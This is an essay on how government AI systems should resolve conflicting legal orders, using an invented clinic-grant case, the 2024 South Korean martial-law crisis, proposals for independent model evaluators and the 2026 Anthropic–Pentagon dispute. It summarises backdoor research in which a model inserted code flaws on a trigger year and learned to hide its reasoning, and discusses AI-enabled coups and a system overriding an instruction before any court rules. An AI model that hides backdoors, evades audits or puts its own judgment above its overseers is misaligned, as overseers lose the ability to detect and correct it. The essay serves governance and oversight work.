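Suppose a federal agency uses an AI system to pay grants to rural clinics. The example is invented, but its legal background resembles that of the American disputes over withheld funds. The statute requires the agency to pay each of 40 clinics $300,000 by 30 September. Any money the agency hasn't paid or committed by then will lapse. A payment takes two days to arrive. The agency can commit money without paying it, and can cancel the commitment later if a court rules that the agency should not have made it.

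On 15 September the budget office, which has already released the $12 million, instructs the agency to withhold all payments while it reviews the programme's efficiency. The system confirms that the instruction is genuine and asks for its legal basis. The budget office cites its power to delay spending for the sake of efficiency. That power exists, so the instruction appears to be within the office's authority.

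For the moment the system can obey both, because the statute sets a deadline and the instruction sets none. If it sends the money by 28 September, it will still meet the deadline. It prepares the payments, tells the budget office about that date, and alerts the agency's head and her lawyers. Congress, the other authority, is hard to notify because a legislature doesn't answer questions about a statute it has passed. The lawyers can instead write to the audit agency that works for Congress, which is the nearest substitute.

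On 22 September a federal judge orders the agency to pay the ten clinics that have sued, with a deadline of 26 September. The system checks the court's own records to confirm that the order is authentic, binds the agency and is still in force. It schedules $3 million for 24 September, the last day it can comply, and tells the budget office at once. The government has two days to ask a higher court to suspend the order. If nobody does, the system pays the clinics, even though the budget office has not withdrawn its instruction.

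The order doesn't mention the other 30 clinics. The statute outranks the instruction and fixes both the sum and the date, so the agency has no more discretion than Postmaster General Kendall had. Some doubt remains because no court has ruled on whether the power to delay spending for efficiency allows a delay that lasts until the money lapses. By 28 September the system still has no answer to its referral, so it commits the $9 million without paying it. This keeps the money from lapsing and complies with the instruction, which forbids only payments. But the clinics can't use the money to pay their nurses until they receive it, and the system should record that the delay harms them.

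Small changes in the facts alter the result.

| Changed fact | What the system does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The statute says the agency "may" pay the clinics | Pays the ten and withholds the rest | The budget office can direct how the agency uses its discretion |
| The instruction came by telephone and nobody will confirm it | Pays all 40 | The system has no verified order against the statute |
| The government appeals, but no court suspends the order | Pays the ten on time | An appeal alone doesn't suspend the order |
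| The budget office also forbids commitments | Pays the ten and asks a court to preserve the other $9 million; if none does, commits it on the last day and reports this | Obeying the instruction would end the dispute by letting the money lapse |
| The budget office never released the money | Neither pays nor commits, and has the agency's lawyers tell the judge at once | Spending unreleased money is an offence, so the judge may need to bind the budget office too |

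The fourth row is the most debatable. In that case, the system acts against an instruction before any court has told it to, but only because the effects of following the instruction would be permanent. A more deferential design would leave that decision to the agency's head.

**A stay on appeal.** Suppose an appeals court suspends the judge's order on 23 September. The system cancels the payments planned for the next day, because the order no longer binds the agency. But the stay does not require the agency to withhold the money. The statute and the budget office's instruction still conflict, now for all 40 clinics, so the system commits the full $12 million and waits. It also keeps the suspended order on file, since the order takes effect again if the stay ends. If the stay ended on 29 September, a payment could no longer arrive before the deadline, but the committed money would still be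 available. If the stay came on 25 September, after the payments had left, the system would not try to recover them unless a court ordered it to.

Suppose instead that on 23 September a second judge, in another part of the country, forbids the agency to pay any clinic. She is hearing a case brought by clinics that the statute's formula left out. The two court orders conflict only over the ten clinics, because the first judge ordered nothing for the other 30. The second order is later and covers more clinics, but neither fact gives it priority, because she has no power to overrule a judge of the same rank.

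The agency's lawyers should tell each judge about the other's order and ask both judges to suspend their orders. They should also ask whether both would let the agency deposit $3 million with one of the courts, much as a holder of disputed property does in interpleader. If the judges sit under different appeals courts, only the Supreme Court has authority over both.

If nobody has answered when the payments are due, every choice will breach an order. The procedure favours holding the committed money, because the agency would struggle to recover a payment that a clinic had already spent. The lawyers should ask for an exception for a clinic that would close without the money, since reopening it might be harder than recovering $300,000. By the payment deadline, the agency's head should be making the decision, because a judge can question her and hold her in contempt.

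### Whom each default empowers

A developer could replace the procedure with one simple tie-breaker. Each default gives somebody an advantage, as the original payments case shows.

| Default | Result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest order | Pays the ten, unless the budget office repeats its instruction | Whoever speaks last |
| Obey the most cautious order | Pays nobody | Whoever prefers inaction |
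| Freeze until the authorities agree | Pays nobody, and the money lapses | Anyone able to issue a contrary order |
| Obey the direct superior | Pays nobody if the agency's head supports the budget office | The executive |
| Follow the procedure above | Pays the ten and commits the rest | Courts, and people who can afford to sue |

Obeying the latest order is the easiest default to exploit, because an authority with its own AI system could repeat its order every second with almost no effort.

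*Most cautious* and *freeze* give the same result here, but they differ when both orders require action. If one authority tells the system to send a grant to a county and another tells it to send the money to a city, neither order is more cautious, but a system that follows *freeze* sends nothing. Freezing makes sense for weapons because it lets one official stop a missile. Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should need approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. But if one official can also stop a pension, pensioners depend on the goodwill of every official with that power. A designer therefore has to ask, for each task, whether wrongly acting or wrongly failing to act would do more harm.

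The best argument for obeying the direct superior is that a minister or president answers to voters for what the office does, and an AI system doesn't. For ordinary disagreements inside a department, this default is also quick and usually right. It fails when the superior is a party to the dispute. A judge could still order the superior to control the system, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this changes little unless the system itself follows court orders. A system loyal only to its superior would break the law whenever it could do so without putting the superior at risk of being held in contempt.

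The procedure has its own bias, since the ten clinics that sued get their money while the others wait. It also gives power to whoever maintains the system's list of authorities and what each can lawfully order. If the executive alone controls that list, it can turn the procedure into the direct-superior default by leaving out the courts. The list should be public, and no single authority should be able to change it in secret.

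### Does this turn the AI into a judge?

The system makes legal judgements, some of them important. It decides whether an instruction is genuine, whether a statute leaves any discretion, and whether a question is still open. Human payment officers already make the same judgements, usually with less time to read the statute. Unlike a judge, neither they nor the system can bind anyone else. Either authority can ask a court to correct the result the next day, as long as the system has preserved the money.

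A harder version of the objection concerns the President, whose interpretations of the law bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require executive-branch systems that would sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan thought in 2025 that there were good arguments for such a requirement, but they wanted the case to be "airtight" because the Supreme Court was receptive to broad claims of executive power. Getting this right has become more important since *Trump v. Slaughter* extended the President's power over independent commissions in 2026.

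The procedure avoids part of the problem. In the payments case, the agency would still have to obey the judge's order to pay the ten clinics, even if the Attorney General issued a formal opinion that the deadline isn't mandatory. For the other 30, the opinion would be a reason to treat the question as open, and the system would commit the money while a court considered the question. So the President's view could delay payment but could not make the money lapse. He may still object that even this overrides his interpretation, and the courts would have to decide whether it does.

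### What if every copy makes the same mistake?

Suppose 1,000 officials each have an independent 2% chance of misreading a new rule. About 20 will get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice the disagreement. If all 1,000 offices instead use the same AI model, and it has a 2% chance of misreading the rule, usually no office will get it wrong, but there is a 2% chance that all of them will. The average is 20 errors in both cases, but the second arrangement is more dangerous because every office would make the same error, so there would be no disagreement between them to reveal it.

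Courts can cause the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that a single district judge could change how every law-following system reads a statute, which would magnify honest mistakes and unusual legal philosophies. They suggest that panels of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases. If 10% of judges held some eccentric view, the chance that a majority of a random three-judge panel held it would be only 2.8%.

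The panel is a good idea for questions that affect every system, though assembling it takes longer than getting a ruling from one judge. For ordinary disputes, it is probably enough to apply each order only to the people it covers. In the payments case, ten of the 40 clinics had won, and the system did not take that as a reason to pay the rest. Limiting orders this way offers less protection when a system acts on predictions of what courts will do, since one ruling could shift all its predictions at once.

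Agencies can also stagger irreversible actions. If a model pays 40 clinics one at a time instead of all within a second, people are more likely to notice that it has misread the formula before it has paid them all. A shared error is also easier to repair once somebody finds it, because one correction reaches every office.

### Is referral too slow?

According to the workshop proceedings, an AI system would lose much of its efficiency if it had to consult human lawyers on every legal question. Under this procedure, the system refers a conflict only if it can't find a way to comply with all the orders and can't rank them. One referral can also cover many cases. The cases of all 40 clinics depend on the same question about the budget office's power, so the system needs only one answer.

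The system could still flood the arbiter with minor conflicts. Officials tolerate many small breaches, such as a payment that arrives three days late, without asking anyone to rule on them. The proceedings include similar worries about privacy law, where fully automated enforcement could apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. If a system treated every missed deadline as a constitutional conflict, its lawyers would soon learn to ignore it. The office should set a threshold, based on the sum or the right at stake, below which its head can settle a conflict.

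An AI system that controls an air defence battery or allocates ambulances, for example, has no time to write to two authorities when their orders conflict. The authorities must agree beforehand on whose order prevails in an emergency and review the decision afterwards. If they can't agree, it would be better not to give the system that task.

For slower work, some delay is useful. Forethought warns that once AI replaces human staff, nobody may be left to refuse or slow down unlawful orders. Kolt and colleagues suggest that compliance with human laws could limit how fast AI systems operate and give people time to intervene. Referral provides some of this delay openly and leaves a record of who asked for what. But delay also helps any authority that gets its way when a deadline passes, as the budget office would on 30 September. An office that can't stop the money or the right from expiring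 while it waits should therefore ask a court for interim protection on the day it discovers the conflict.

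## Is it safer for an AI to answer to one authority or to several?

A designer could prevent most conflicting orders by making a government's AI systems answer to a single authority, such as the president. No system would then face Captain Little's problem, but one person would control a workforce that never refuses an order. If the systems also answered to a legislature and the courts, those bodies could stop misuse, but they could also delay or contradict a government that is doing nothing wrong.

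### The case for one chain of command

Voters elect a president but not the civil service. Jack Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that presidents as early as Thomas Jefferson tried to control the bureaucracy. His guest, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, thinks the main obstacle has been managerial, not legal. About three million civilians work in the executive branch, and no president has time to supervise more than a few of them.

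In December 2025, Rozenshtein thought AI could ease this problem within three to five years. He imagines an "oracle" that officials must consult before they adopt a policy. Developers would train it on the president's speeches and public statements, giving more weight to recent ones. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and use his comments to correct it. The effect would be greatest on routine decisions about individuals, which make up most of what the executive branch does. For example, a president could make the scoring of asylum applications stricter or more lenient across the country at once.

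A single chain of command also makes responsibility clearer. If the asylum system turned away people it should have admitted, voters would know whom to blame, and the president couldn't say that a committee or a court had set the rules. And an AI with only one principal can't exploit disagreements between principals.

The argument about responsibility is weaker if the system acts on predictions of what the president wants. Goldsmith raised the case of a suspected drug-smuggling boat that American forces struck twice in September 2025. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein thought, based on Trump's record, that Trump would certainly have ordered it. A system trained on the same record might have made the same prediction, and Trump could then have disowned the result. Rozenshtein answers that human subordinates have to guess too, so an AI only has to guess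 better than they do. But a president can dismiss a subordinate who guesses wrong. For serious decisions, a system should therefore act on orders that somebody gave.

Goldsmith also doubts that a president would want one oracle to decide everything, because discussion between departments brings up facts the president doesn't know. A sensible president might prefer several systems, each trained on the judgement of an expert he trusts. The systems would still be under a single chain of command, since he would choose the experts.

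Rozenshtein himself isn't sure that more presidential control is desirable. He notes another view of democracy, in which a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service expresses the people's wishes better than one election does. He suggests asking how you would feel if the other party's president had the same power. Goldsmith replied that an elected president whose AI obeys the law is not a dictator. He is right about such a president, but nobody has yet shown how to build an AI that reliably follows the law, and someone other than the president would have to check that it did.

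### The case for several

Forethought notes that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can refuse. AI could remove that need. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that matches human experts. The danger it describes requires systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when it published the analysis. A government wouldn't have to automate its whole army for the danger to arise, because in the past a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep the other units from intervening.

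Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy their systems from several suppliers. Using several suppliers also reduces the risk that one hidden flaw affects every system.

Naming several authorities isn't enough, though, if the AI isn't told which takes priority. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country hurries to replace its soldiers with robots because it fears a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never specify which comes first. In some situations the robots then carry out his illegal orders, effectively answering to him alone.

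A legislature or court can also stop unlawful projects much smaller than a coup, such as a database that a statute forbids. At present it does this by giving orders to people. If officials have handed the work to an AI system that takes orders only from the president, a court has to rely on the president to pass its order on.

### South Korea, December 2024

Forethought cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 as an example of a safeguard that AI could remove. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law late on 3 December, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. The constitution lets a president declare martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly could therefore end the emergency, although it commanded no soldiers.

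| Time | Order or decision | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law | The army's chief of staff takes charge and bans political activity, including the Assembly's |
| From about 11 p.m. | Police chiefs close the Assembly's gates | Officers obey, but many members still get in, some by climbing the fence |
| About midnight | The defence minister sends special forces to the Assembly | They arrive by helicopter and later break windows to enter |
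| About 12:30 a.m. | Yoon tells their commander to break down the doors and bring the members out | The troops remove nobody |
| About 1 a.m. | The 190 members present, out of 300, vote unanimously to end martial law | The troops begin to leave |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon lifts martial law | His cabinet approves, and the emergency ends |

Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove members. The Constitutional Court rejected this when it unanimously dismissed him from office in April 2025. It found that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly.

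Individuals made different choices. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, sent his troops into the building but testified that he thought the order to bring members out was unlawful. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's garrison testified that he received a similar order and told a unit heading to the Assembly not to cross the bridge. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, said he declined to help arrest politicians. Some of this testimony came from officers who faced prosecution and had good reason to play down their obedience, but it fits what happened in the building.

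Most people obeyed the early orders, and the resistance came at the last step, often as slowness instead of open refusal. The officers who held back before one o'clock had no contrary order from the Assembly, which hadn't voted yet, so they were judging Yoon's order by itself. Their conduct is therefore better evidence for letting subordinates refuse plainly illegal orders than for giving them a second superior.

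The second authority mattered after the vote, when everyone involved knew that the president had a legal duty to end martial law. An AI system that answered only to Yoon would have carried on until half past four. One that also recognised the Assembly's vote could have stopped at one o'clock. But neither system would have helped if obedient machines had emptied the chamber at midnight, before the members could vote. The members had about two and a half hours to assemble and vote, partly because people carried out Yoon's orders slowly.

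### What carries over from human agencies

Refusal by subordinates is the safeguard that carries over least well to AI. Suppose an unlawful plan needs five commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is 33%. If five copies of one model replace them, either all obey or all refuse, so the chance that the plan goes ahead is 80%. Real commanders influence one another, so the true gap is smaller, but Yoon's plan did depend on many people who decided separately.

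Weak incentives, on the other hand, should matter less for an AI. They arose in the common agency model because the agent disliked risk to his pay, and a system with no pay or career has no such dislike. But the people around the system still have careers, and its developer still wants contracts, so an agency could influence the AI by rewarding the developer.

The freedom that agencies have in the spatial model probably applies to AI systems too, because principals who disagree with each other can't overturn a policy, whether an official or a machine chose it. An AI system can use this freedom without having aims of its own, because whoever set its defaults has already made the choice. That person could be a junior engineer who never thought of the setting as policy.

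Oversight could become easier, because overseers have less reason to leave checking to one another when it takes little effort. Forethought thinks AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they produce written records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. It proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively, that the law treat the logs as federal records, and that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee.

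On balance, these differences favour letting one authority set an AI's tasks and several inspect it or stop it from acting unlawfully. Having a single authority set the tasks keeps control of the AI linked to an election and avoids contradictory goals. Letting other authorities stop the AI partly replaces the check that subordinates would have provided by refusing. Those authorities should use this power only through legal forms such as a court order or a vote.

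### An evaluator outside the executive

An overseer can stop a system only if it notices that something is wrong. The Foundation for American Innovation describes how hard that can be. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behaviour away only taught the model to hide its reasoning. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data found the goal, but the team that could only ask the model questions, as most outside auditors do, failed to find it.

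In the United States, the bodies that could test government AI for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch. They include the National Security Agency and a centre for AI standards in the Commerce Department. The Foundation expects them to look hard for loyalty to a foreign state or to the developer, but thinks they have no reason to look for loyalty to the executive itself. The executive also makes many decisions that affect AI companies, including those on government contracts, security approvals, antitrust cases and export licences for chips. The executive wouldn't have to ask for a biased model, because a company can guess what the officials who test its products would like to see.

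The Foundation therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator that the president doesn't control, either inside GAO, Congress's audit agency, or as a new body. It would have legal authority to test both the models that agencies use and the commercial versions that most offices rely on, and it would report to Congress and publish its findings where possible. Independent researchers could start testing the commercial versions now, since congressional staff already use them. The Foundation adds that companies might welcome the tests, because a company pressured to insert a hidden loyalty could truthfully say that someone would find it.

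That last claim depends on how much access the evaluator has, and the planted-goal experiment suggests that the evaluator would need the weights and training data. The choice of institution also matters more since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president can now dismiss the heads of most new commissions. GAO avoids this only because it is part of the legislative branch. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to GAO's head, because Congress can remove him. So GAO could test a model and report on it, but probably couldn't order an agency to stop using it.

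GAO has its own bias, because it has no more reason to look for loyalty to Congress than the executive has to look for loyalty to the president. Having both test the same models would be better than moving the job from one to the other, because each would look for the loyalty that the other would prefer to overlook.

### The developer as a further authority

Few public offices train their own models, so the developer may have some say over what an office can do with its AI. Anthropic and the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) fought over this in 2026.

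American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped all but two, which forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

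On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

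The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
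| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reasons | Anthropic was no adversary; the government had punished it for its criticism and given it no prior hearing | The supplier's actions count, not its motives; the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

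Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. But the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. The California judge relied on the department's four-page justification, in which it complained of Anthropic's hostility in the press. She also cited an email of 4 March in which a senior official told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. That makes it hard to believe that the department feared sabotage, but the Washington ruling didn't require such a fear.

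The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. The Washington court had refused to suspend it in April because it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit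 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who may limit a government's lawful use?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. In the government's view, Congress and the Constitution already limit the armed forces, and a company that adds its own limits takes decisions away from people whom voters can remove. The Department of War also worried that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

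Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but it defended two limits of its own. It didn't think Claude could run lethal autonomous weapons reliably, which a manufacturer is well placed to judge. On surveillance, it also argued that AI makes possible things existing law was never written to address. That is a policy judgement, which a company has no better claim to make than anyone else. But a supplier doesn't need public authority to decline a sale, and the department is free to buy from somebody else without a reason. Both courts could accept that, but they differed over what the government may do to a supplier that declines.

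Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and risking a designation. If the ruling stands, other developers have a strong reason not to write limits the executive dislikes, and the leverage that worries the Foundation for American Innovation would have a precedent behind it.

A developer has little control over a model already in use but a great deal over its successor. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, enforce its usage policy by technical means, or change or switch off a model in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. The Washington judges answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training,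 and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Both points are correct, so an office should test each new version as carefully as it tested the first.

A limit that the developer publishes before the sale and doesn't change is like any other product feature, and the office can plan around it or buy something else. But if the office has to ask the developer for permission case by case, the developer becomes another superior. A senior official testified that Anthropic proposed something close to this in December 2025, when its leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the department had a fair objection to that arrangement, but a much weaker one to the fixed limits.

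Congress could make the question less important by setting the limits itself. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Legislators could use the annual defence bill to replace the directive with a statute, which would bind the department whichever company's model it used.
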